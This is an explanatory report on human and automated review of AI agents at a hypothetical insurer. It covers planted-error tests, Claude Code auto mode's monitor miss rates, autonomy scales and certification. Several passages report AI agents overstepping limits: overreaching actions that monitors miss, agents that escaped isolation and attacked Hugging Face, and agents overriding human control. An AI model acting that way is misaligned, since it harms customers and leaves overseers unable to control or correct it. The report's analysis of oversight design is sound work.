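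A similar pattern appears in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. Part of that gap existed before the agents did, since people reviewed only about 50% of changes from the same kind of developer in early 2024.

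### Measuring whether review works

The insurer can monitor its reviewers' work with four measures.

*Queue age* is how long items have been waiting. A rising age is an early sign of saturation, and it pressures reviewers to hurry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if nobody answers its request. Otherwise, requests would be approved automatically when the queue is overloaded.

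*Time spent* can show that a review was too quick to be a real check, since nobody can check a forty-page claim in ten seconds. A long review time is weaker evidence that the clerk checked the claim, because the clerk may have left it open during lunch.

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or refuse. Organisations often take a low rate as evidence that their agents are reliable, but it has at least two explanations. Suppose reviewers never refuse a correct recommendation. Then

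override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers catch

Two insurers can have the same 1% override rate but let through different numbers of wrong recommendations. If 2% of the first insurer's recommendations are wrong and its reviewers catch half of them, 10 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 get through. If 10% of the second insurer's are wrong and its reviewers catch a tenth of them, 90 get through.

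Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Most of the permission requests are probably for safe commands, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

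The insurer can distinguish between these explanations by measuring the share of *planted errors* that reviewers catch. It adds claims with wrong recommendations to the clerks' queue and counts how many they refuse. In the example above, the first group of clerks would catch about half and the second about a tenth. The software must block payment on any planted claim that a clerk approves.

A useful estimate needs a fair number of planted claims. If clerks catch 16 out of 20, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. The insurer could plant 100 in a month by adding five each working day. The errors should resemble real ones, including subtle ones such as an outdated price limit, because clerks who catch a payment of $1 million may still miss a $500 underpayment. Five planted errors a day would outnumber the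 1.8 real ones among the alerts. If this makes clerks more careful, the test will overestimate how well they do without it.

Reviewers' sense of control is a poor substitute for these measures. Yan's participants felt similarly in control under all three approval systems she tested, although the systems blocked quite different shares of unwanted actions.

### Reducing the load

Sorting actions by risk lets reviewers focus on the ones that need their attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It blocks prohibited actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. ("Choosing a level of autonomy for each function" covers which functions need approval.) The method depends on sorting actions correctly, which is hard for actions like the edit to the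 price guide.

People may also hesitate to settle decisions in advance. Yan let 35 participants each write four rules for whole categories of action, such as spending money, and 114 of the 140 rules were "ask me". These participants saw 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for participants who were asked about every action, but they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because participants approved them when asked.

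Checking a random sample is a good way to estimate how often the agents are wrong, but it stops few individual errors. If clerks thoroughly check 50 random claims out of 1,000, they will stop only about 5% of the mistakes. They could also easily miss a rare fault. If 1% of claims have it, a sample of 50 will include none of those claims 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

Grouping related actions helps reviewers understand them and manage the workload. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as with the $9,000 claim paid in two halves. Reviewing whole claims also leaves fewer items to check, but each review takes longer, and the insurer would still need 56 people at 20 minutes a claim. The insurer could have clerks approve the agent's plan instead, but the agent might then depart from it.

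### Letting a model approve routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for approval with automated checks. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A model reviews most other actions. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions.

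Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

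In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. These results support using the model instead of a tired person for routine approvals, but they don't support replacing a careful reviewer with it. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

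The results also depend heavily on the cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The account is second-hand and the test was unusually hard, but claims work often involves ambiguous instructions. If a manager tells the agents to "clear the outstanding claims", a model might treat that as permission to pay disputed ones.

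If Anthropic's published rates held for the insurer, a reviewing model would block about 80 harmless actions a day and, on average, 1.7 of the two harmful ones. One person could review all of these, but might still approve harmful actions. In another of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. The insurer should therefore run planted-error tests on the model and the reviewer together.

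### Slowing the agents

The insurer can also limit the number of claims the agents process to what its reviewers can check. If every claim needs a 20-minute check and the insurer has ten reviewers, the agents should complete no more than 180 claims a day. This leaves enough time for each check, but customers wait longer and the insurer loses much of the benefit of using agents. The limit also achieves nothing if the reviewers approve everything.

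A temporary limit is easier to justify. After a storm, the harness could pause new assessments whenever the oldest alert has waited more than a day, and resume them once the reviewers catch up. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output. A manager with only an output target would have a strong reason to switch the limit off.

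## Scales of agent autonomy

The insurer's reviewers can't check everything, so the insurer has to decide where a person must be involved and where the agents may carry on alone. Researchers and industry bodies have published numbered scales that describe the options. The same number can mean different things on different scales, and none of them is enough to show how dangerous an agent is.

### Five roles for the user

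Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on what remains for the user to do. They treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice developers make, whatever the agent is capable of.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the user is involved | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | Throughout | Starts or approves each of the agent's actions |
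| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Frequently | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, after hearing the user's views | Agent | When the agent needs expertise or preferences | Comments, asks for changes, pauses the agent |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | When the agent is stuck or an action needs approval | Approves or refuses, and sets the conditions for asking |
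| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | Never, except to watch | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

Suppose a customer claims $2,000 for a burst pipe. At Level 1, a clerk works out what to check and asks the agent to find the policy's clause on water damage. The agent may suggest looking at the plumber's invoice too, but it does nothing until she agrees. She calculates the payment herself.

At Level 2, the agent drafts a list of checks. The clerk adds one and decides to phone the plumber herself, while the agent compares the bill with the price guide. Both record their findings in the same file, and she can correct the agent's figures or finish its part of the work.

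At Level 3, the agent does nearly all the work but asks the clerk open questions, such as what a fair price is for drying a room in that district. She can request changes but may not be able to edit the assessment directly. At Level 4, the agent decides on a price itself and asks her only to confirm the payment, because the insurer has told it to seek approval for payments of that size. It also contacts her if it can't open the invoice.

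At Level 5, the agent assesses the claim and pays it. If it can't open the invoice, it finds another way to get the figure. The clerk can follow all this in the log, but if she sees a mistake, all she can do is shut the agent down.

Feng and colleagues don't consider higher levels better. They recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and Level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, and they accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The lower levels also let people practise their skills.

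### Setting autonomy by function

Engineers faced a similar choice long before language models. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could yet work on the seabed alone. So engineers gave part of the work to the computer on a remote-controlled vehicle and left the planning to a person at the surface. In one experimental system, an operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with a button and take back control at any moment.

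Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale for such systems. Later writers usually give it in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
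| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

This scale makes some distinctions that Feng and colleagues' scale does not. Levels 7 to 10 all resemble their Level 5, but differ from one another in what the person finds out. Level 6 has no clear equivalent in their scale, and it would be a poor choice for an insurer with overworked reviewers.

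Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. One difficulty is that a system may be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can set the degree of automation separately for each. The insurer might do so as follows:

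| Function | In a claim | Automation | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading the documents and finding the policy | Full | Nothing routinely |
| Analysing it | Comparing the bill with the policy and calculating the sum owed | Full | Nothing routinely |
| Choosing | Deciding to pay, refuse or investigate | Little: the agent suggests one decision | Makes the decision |
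| Acting | Sending the money or the refusal | Little: the agent prepares it | Releases it |

The division exists because the insurer can still correct a misread document before anyone acts on it, while a customer may already have spent a wrong payment. A single rating for the entire system, such as "Level 4" or "Level 8", would lose this distinction.

But full automation of the first two functions affects the others. The clerk who approved a $1,000 payment instead of $1,500 made the final decision, but the agents had already chosen the information she saw. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The clerk's job changes from assessing claims to judging summaries. She can judge them properly only if she can open the invoice and the price guide and has time to read them.

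The model is useful for dividing up work, but there is less support for using it to predict how well people and machines will perform together. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation in complex industrial processes, report that such models have been of little use for predicting performance there. An insurer should therefore test its own arrangement of agents and clerks, even if the table looks sensible.

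### The same number with different meanings

In January 2026, Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes guidance on computer security, proposed a scale of agent autonomy in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). His proposal does not make the scale an Alliance standard. He borrowed the idea from the car industry, where manufacturers, regulators and insurers all understand "Level 2" to mean that the driver must keep watching the road. He estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations using agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy.

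*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes another scale, the "Allowed Autonomy Level", based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. According to the paper, most real applications will probably stay within the scale's first three levels. The table compares the three scales.

| Level | Feng and colleagues | Reavis | *Separating Capability from Permission* |
|---|---|---|---|
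| 0 | – | The AI informs, and people take every action | – |
| 1 | The user leads and the agent helps on request | A person approves each action | The agent does a single limited task when called ("hands on") |
| 2 | The user and agent share the work | A person approves a plan, and the AI carries it out | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | The agent leads and consults the user | The AI acts alone within set limits and refers other cases to a person | The agent carries out several steps under supervision ("eyes on") |
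| 4 | The user only approves actions or removes obstacles | People watch for anomalies and intervene | "Mind on" |
| 5 | The user can only watch or switch the agent off | The AI sets its own goals and may modify its own behaviour | The agent has operational authority within set policies ("mind off") |

Suppose the insurer's payment agent can pay up to $5,000 on its own but needs a clerk's approval for anything larger. Reavis would put it at Level 3, since one of his examples is an AI that approves expenses up to $1,000. Feng and colleagues would put it at Level 4, because the clerk's only role is to approve certain actions. If the insurer's rules banned agents above Level 3, this one would be allowed under Reavis's scale but not under Feng and colleagues'.

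The difference at Level 5 is more serious. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a Level 5 agent completes its assigned task without help, while Reavis's scale also lets it choose the task. An insurer might reasonably let an agent sort incoming post without help, but it is hard to see why it would want a claims agent with goals of its own.

Level names can be as confusing as level numbers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which Level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the person calls on the AI for advice. At Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant and the agent calls on them. An organisation that uses a scale should name it alongside every number and write out who approves what. At least one framework for companies that build their own agents, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), uses Feng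 and colleagues' scale, so insurers may well encounter it.

### What a level leaves out

A single autonomy level can hide large differences between functions. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* gives the example of a system that is good at choosing but offers little help with acting. Some scales give such a system no unambiguous level. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by rating each function separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers software security, goes further and sets a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of a system's life. For example, an insurer could let an agent edit a test copy of the price guide freely but require approval for every change to the real one.

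This answer seems right, but it loses some of the simplicity that made a scale attractive. Reavis asks whether one system should have different levels for different actions, and worries that the framework would become unwieldy. A short table can cover three agents with a few functions each. A company with thousands of agents would have to group similar functions, and would again lose some of the detail.

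A level describes how people and an agent interact, which is only part of the risk. An agent that sorts post at Level 5 could do far less damage than one that pays claims at Level 4. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that can do so once a user clicks "approve" belong on different levels but carry similar risks. The click adds protection only if the user checks the request, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command.

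Defenders of scales can reply that nobody should use a level as the sole measure of risk, as Reavis says of his own proposal. The Cloud Security Alliance's risk assessment method treats autonomy as one of four factors, alongside how critical the system is, what it can access and how far damage could spread. Reavis also suggests a table that matches each combination of level and capability with suitable controls, and he doubts whether any AI should handle financial transactions at his Level 4. "Choosing a level of autonomy for each function" covers how the insurer can combine these factors.

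An autonomy level also means little if software doesn't enforce it. Reavis gives the example of a policy that allows an AI to change only test systems, while nothing prevents it from changing the live ones.

These scales are hardest to apply to groups of agents. Feng and colleagues count whoever makes a request as the user, even if it is another agent. Suppose the assessment agent acts only when the intake agent calls it, and the payment agent acts only when the assessment agent calls it. Both could qualify for Level 1, because their "user" plans the work and starts every action. Yet a claim could go from the customer's upload to the final payment without any employee seeing it.

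Feng and colleagues point out that if every agent in a group were at Level 1, all of them would wait for instructions, while a group of only Level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or debug it. They expect a mixture, or many Level 2 agents, to work better. But this advice is about making the group useful, and following it doesn't guarantee that any of the agents' users are people.

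A better reply is to rate the whole chain as well as each agent in it, and to count only people as users. The insurer's three agents together would then be at Level 5 if clerks could only read the log and stop the system. The insurer would also need limits for the whole group, such as a cap on the agents' combined spending.

### The dispute over full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls, and argues against building those at the top of the scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, chooses which tool to use, and decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the top, the agent is fully autonomous, which the paper defines as being able to write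 and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people give up control as agents rise through these levels, and that risks grow as a result. Language models produce false information that looks correct. If people control each step, such an error may affect only one answer, but an agent with more control can pick the wrong tool because of it and build later steps on the result. An attacker who hijacks an agent may extract private data, use it to harm the user's reputation or finances, and find more victims. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could also override human control. The researchers accept that autonomy makes agents more helpful, but conclude that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

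To reach this conclusion, they collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them by the values at stake, such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. For each value, they judged whether more autonomy increases the risk, brings both risks and benefits, or leaves in place a risk that exists at every level. This helps identify what could go wrong, but it shows only whether each risk grows with autonomy, not how large it is. It therefore supports more caution at higher levels but doesn't establish that the top level is always unacceptable.

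The best answer to Mitchell and colleagues is that keeping a person involved doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Feng and colleagues suggest that a user who can't follow complex information could make the result worse, and that full autonomy may be justified where the agent can't affect the outside world. The evidence on tired reviewers supports this answer, since Anthropic's automated checks caught most of the dangerous commands that its testers had approved. If human approval works that badly, limiting what the agent can access and making its actions reversible may protect people better.

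This answer is a good objection to a rule that a person must take part in everything, but much of it doesn't apply to Mitchell and colleagues' definition. An agent in a sealed test environment is still subject to constraints that people set in advance, so it can be at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 without being fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. The two groups disagree less than their titles and levels suggest. Reavis also thinks that no company should deploy agents at Level 5 of his own scale today, because adequate controls don't yet exist.

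They could still disagree about how far to trust the constraints. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. A developer may thus unintentionally build an agent that can exceed its constraints. But Mitchell and colleagues' emphasis on code could lead an insurer to overlook simpler dangers. A payment agent with one fixed tool for sending money could cause heavy losses without writing any code.

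There are strong arguments against agents that can escape their constraints, but much weaker ones against letting any agent finish a task alone, and their strength depends on the task.

### Measuring and certifying autonomy

A buyer has little reason to trust a supplier's claim that its agent "operates at Level 3" unless someone else can check it. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body, which Feng and colleagues suggest could be AISI, METR or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

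Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If the insurer gave its assessment agent a new tool for editing the claims database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though perhaps through a quicker procedure. Other agents could read certificates too, so the insurer's agents could, for example, refuse quotes from a repair firm's uncertified agent.

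To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*. The testers choose a required success rate and first run the agent without help. They then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeds. Suppose the insurer requires 95% accuracy on 200 test claims:

| Round | Help available to the agent | Claims right (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 88% |
| 2 | Approvals and refusals | 91% |
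| 3 | Expertise and preferences as well | 96% |

The agent would be at Level 3, because it needs a consultant to reach 95%. Testing can be expensive, since an agent at Level 1 would need five rounds. To save money, the testers can start at the level they expect and move up or down.

This test has a safety weakness because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well, whereas the certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does without a person. An agent that never asks anyone anything and pays 20% of claims wrongly would fail the first round and so miss Level 5, even though it acts entirely alone. Feng and colleagues would have testers examine logs of the user's involvement, which might expose the problem, but the insurer should also check directly whether the agent stops when it doesn't receive the approval it is supposed to wait for.

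Cihon and colleagues propose inspecting the agent's code instead. This avoids the cost and danger of running the agent, and could reveal, for instance, whether an approval point exists. But Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. An inspector could find the approval point without learning that the agent's requests are too vague for a clerk to judge.

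Certificates would also be awkward for products such as Codex, whose users can change the approval settings. An insurer would learn little about the version it runs from a certificate for the highest possible level, so the certificate would have to specify the settings and the insurer would have to lock them.

Feng and colleagues present certificates and assisted evaluations as early ideas, and report no trial of either. They assigned levels to existing products, placing Microsoft Copilot at Level 1 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. Staufer and colleagues documented autonomy and control in their index of agents. Buyers can use this work to compare products, but not to verify how an agent behaves in a particular company. Reavis says he has not resolved what an audit of autonomy would involve or what evidence it would need.

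## Choosing a level of autonomy for each function

A scale of autonomy sets out the options, but the insurer still has to choose one for each function. It can do so in six steps:

1. Divide the work into functions.
2. For each function, judge how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, what the agent can reach, and how easily a person can check the result.
3. Choose a level of autonomy.
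4. Enforce that level through permissions.
5. Match the monitoring to it.
6. Name a person who answers for it.

### Dividing the work and judging each part

The insurer's three agents perform more than three functions. The payment agent might send $300 to the account on a customer's file, send $20,000 to it, or change the account number before paying, and a mistake would cost a different amount in each case. The insurer should split the work into separate functions wherever the consequences of an error change.

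Some functions may not need an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that fixed workflows serve some tasks better. For example, ordinary code could subtract the excess from every claim, which would prevent two agents from both subtracting it from the same claim.

When the insurer estimates harm, it should include losses to customers. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money, so it would look harmless in the insurer's own accounts.

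Whether anyone can undo an error depends partly on whether someone notices it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. An agent's refusal of a customer's request looks easier to reverse, since the customer can complain, but some customers will accept the refusal and never learn that it was wrong.

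An agent's reach includes all the tools, data and systems it can use, whether or not its task requires them. An assessment agent that only needs to read the price guide can damage the guide if its login allows edits. The insurer should either remove the edit access or judge the function by everything the agent could do with that access.

What a person can usefully contribute depends on how easy the agent's work is to check. A clerk can compare an amount with an invoice in a few minutes, but she has to read the policy and the plumber's report to judge whether a leak was sudden or slow. If an error would be serious and the result is hard to check, having her approve the agent's decision achieves little. It is better for her to decide from the documents herself, with the agent finding the relevant passages.

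The insurer might end up with these choices, using Feng and colleagues' levels:

| Function | Harm of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Agent's reach | Checking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents and fill in the record | Small, but later steps rely on it | Yes, before payment | One claim's documents | Easy | Agent works alone (Level 5) |
| Pay up to $300 to the account on file | Small | Rarely | One account | Easy | Agent works alone (Level 5), within a daily cap |
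| Pay more than $300 | Larger | Rarely | One account | Slower | Clerk approves (Level 4) |
| Edit the price guide | Small per claim, but repeated | The edit, but not the payments based on it | Every later claim | Moderate | Clerk approves (Level 4) |
| Refuse a claim | Up to the whole claim | Only if someone notices | One customer | Hard | Clerk decides, agent looks things up (Level 1) |
| Change a customer's bank account | The whole payment | Rarely, once money has gone | Every later payment to that customer | Easy, by phone | Agent has no access |

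The insurer can't choose the level from a risk score alone, because IMDA counts autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely, so the score itself depends on the level. The insurer can instead propose a level, estimate the risk at that level, and then lower the level or narrow the permissions until the remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

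### Permissions, monitoring and an owner

IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits in software to instructions in a prompt, so the payment tool itself should hold anything above $300.

Fintech News Singapore describes SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), a proposal that the Monetary Authority of Singapore developed with banks and technology companies to enforce such limits in financial firms. Software between the agent and the firm's systems checks each proposed action against the agent's identity, its authority and the firm's limits, then approves it, rejects it, sends it to a person, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. The insurer's version might approve a $300 payment to the account on file, allow but flag a second payment on the same claim, send a $2,000 payment to a clerk and reject any payment to an unknown account.

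The agent must not be able to choose among these outcomes itself, because an agent that could label its own payments "routine" would in effect set its own level of autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership, recommends that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. IMDA adds that the software should refuse an action by default when the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor can be reached.

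The insurer also has to decide how long an approval lasts. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which IMDA describes, an approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while an approval to run commands on the computer can be permanent for a project. This seems backwards because commands can do more damage than edits, though CodeBuddy can ask again if a command looks suspicious. When a clerk at the insurer approves one payment to a repair firm, that approval should not cover the next payment.

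Monitoring should depend on both the agent's level of autonomy and the harm it could do. If an agent acts alone and nobody can undo the action, an automated check has to finish before the agent acts. For the intake agent's records, checking a sample later may be enough, provided this catches serious errors before payment. Partnership on AI says agents also need closer real-time monitoring when they can choose and combine their own tools or remember things between sessions. If a clerk approves the action, the insurer also needs to plant errors to see whether she catches them.

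Finally, each function needs an owner with the authority to lower its level of autonomy. Several people may share the other duties. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among the use case's owner, a technology risk team, the developers and the people who review the drafts. At the insurer, one named manager should be accountable for the decision to let agents propose edits to the price guide, even if engineers maintain the software and clerks approve the edits.

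### What one company chose

Dayos, which sells office automation software, describes its choices in IMDA's framework. It replaced its internal IT help desk software with an agent that reads every request. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
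|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, which the employee who asked for it confirms or rejects; no engineer takes part |
| 30% | Updates to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | Nothing |

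Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a selection of the requests in the first group. Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, and it has an interest in reporting a good result because it sells the platform it built the agent on.

Dayos considers every action in the first group reversible, but that is doubtful for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access granted by mistake, but the employee may already have read a confidential file. The employee's confirmation offers little protection, because the person confirming is the one who wrongly gains access. An access request may also amount to a change of permissions, which Dayos puts in the group the agent doesn't handle. An insurer that sorts its work by type should look for such overlaps, because an agent might treat a risky request as a routine one.

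Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, was more cautious with work closer to claims assessment. Its agents extract information from tax records, company reports and other documents, draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth, and carry out checks. People review the results at critical points and make every decision. IMDA's account of this system doesn't include error rates either, so neither case shows that the levels of autonomy were right.

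### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help the insurer choose between reviewing every case and reviewing a sample. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review removes a share d of that loss, so the insurer should review each case when

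p × L × d > c

Suppose the agent makes a small payment, with a 1% chance of an error that would lose $300. Reviewers catch 80% of errors, and a three-minute review costs $3. Reviewing the payment would save an expected 0.01 × $300 × 0.8 = $2.40, less than the $3 cost, so the insurer should check only a sample of such payments.

Now suppose the agent proposes to refuse a $20,000 claim, with a 2% chance of being wrong. The expected saving from review is 0.02 × $20,000 × 0.8 = $320. Even if a proper check takes 20 minutes and costs $20, the insurer should review every such refusal.

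Under this rule, at a 1% error rate, a three-minute check pays for itself once the loss exceeds $375, and a 20-minute check once it exceeds $2,500. These figures assume that both checks catch 80% of errors, which is probably too high for the short one. The loss is what an error would cost, which may be much less than the payment. If a $2,000 payment is $100 too high, the loss is $100.

If the insurer doesn't have enough reviewers for every case that passes the test, it can rank cases by the expected saving per minute of review. Reviewing a refusal saves $16 a minute and reviewing a small payment saves $0.80, so reviewers should start with the refusals.

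The rule compares reviewing with not reviewing, so it doesn't establish that the agent should do the work at all. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, each error costs $1,000, and hurried reviewers catch only 5% of the errors. A review would save $2.50 on average, less than its $3 cost, but without review the agent's errors would cost an average of $50 a case. The insurer should then improve the reviews or take the decision away from the agent.

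### Where the rule fails

The rule treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for a flaw that affects many claims at once. An error rate of 1% could mean that about 10 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims are handled wrongly every day, or that all 1,000 are handled wrongly on one day in a hundred. At $300 an error, both patterns cost an average of $3,000 a day, but with the second the insurer loses $300,000 in one day.

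The insurer can fix this by applying the rule to whatever the claims have in common, such as the price guide. Suppose a bad edit to the guide causes the insurer to underpay 50 claims a day by $500 each, and nobody notices for 20 days. The loss is $500,000. If 1% of edits are this bad and reviewers catch 80% of them, each review saves an average of $4,000, which justifies hours of work on an edit that looks trivial. Sampling is also worth more than the rule implies, because one underpaid claim in the sample can lead the insurer to all the others.

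Some harms have no obvious price. An agent might reveal a customer's medical history to a neighbour, or refuse claims from one district more often than similar claims from another. If the insurer put a dollar figure on these harms, the answer would depend mostly on a made-up number, so it is better to set requirements before applying the rule, such as having a person decide every refusal. The insurer would also have to compare decisions across groups of customers, because that requirement alone would not reveal unequal treatment.

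The insurer may not know the error rate p either, particularly for a new agent. For the small payment above, review becomes worthwhile once p exceeds 1.25%. To estimate an error rate near 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point, the insurer must check about 6,000 payments thoroughly. For the $20,000 refusal, a rough estimate is enough, because a 20-minute review is worthwhile unless p is below 0.125%. While p is unknown, it is safer to review everything or to keep the agent's reach very small.

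The rule can also change the error rate. If fraudsters learn that nobody reviews payments of up to $300, they will submit more false claims for $290. The insurer should review some small payments at random and avoid publishing the limit.

Finally, the law may require a person to make the decision or be available for an appeal, whatever the result of the calculation. EU data protection law, for example, restricts some fully automated decisions. The insurer has to identify such decisions first and apply the rule only to the rest.

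### What official guidance recommends

The three main guides agree on much of what an organisation should judge but differ on what it should then do.

| | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to judge | Impact and likelihood, including access, reversibility, autonomy and complexity | Impact, likelihood and reversibility of each action | Stakes, reversibility and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do) |
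| What to do about serious risks | Require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Require human approval for high-impact actions | Add layers of automated monitoring that can stop the agent or alert a person |
| Which uses are suitable | Those whose remaining risk the organisation can accept | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Sets no general limit |

The most important difference is in what agents may be used for. An insurer that strictly followed the Five Eyes advice to limit agents to low-risk work could not give them medical reports or let them pay claims. Yet the same guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. These approvals would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. One way to reconcile the two is to read the limit as a starting point, since the agencies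 also recommend beginning with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. On that reading, the insurer would start with agents that sort documents containing no sensitive data.

None of the three guides includes ease of checking among its main factors. This omission matters because all three rely on people to handle at least some of the serious cases. Dayos's question about whether a person can realistically review each step covers this factor. The guides also don't set numerical thresholds, so two insurers could follow the same guide and choose very different levels of autonomy.

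### What the law requires

None of these guides is binding. Compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Five Eyes agencies' recommendations carry a disclaimer that they are not legal advice, and Partnership on AI is not a regulator. A financial regulator helped to write SAFR, but according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

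The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human oversight duty for high-risk systems, Article 14, does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists it among the duties the Commission proposed to postpone, and the final amendments are now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, report that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

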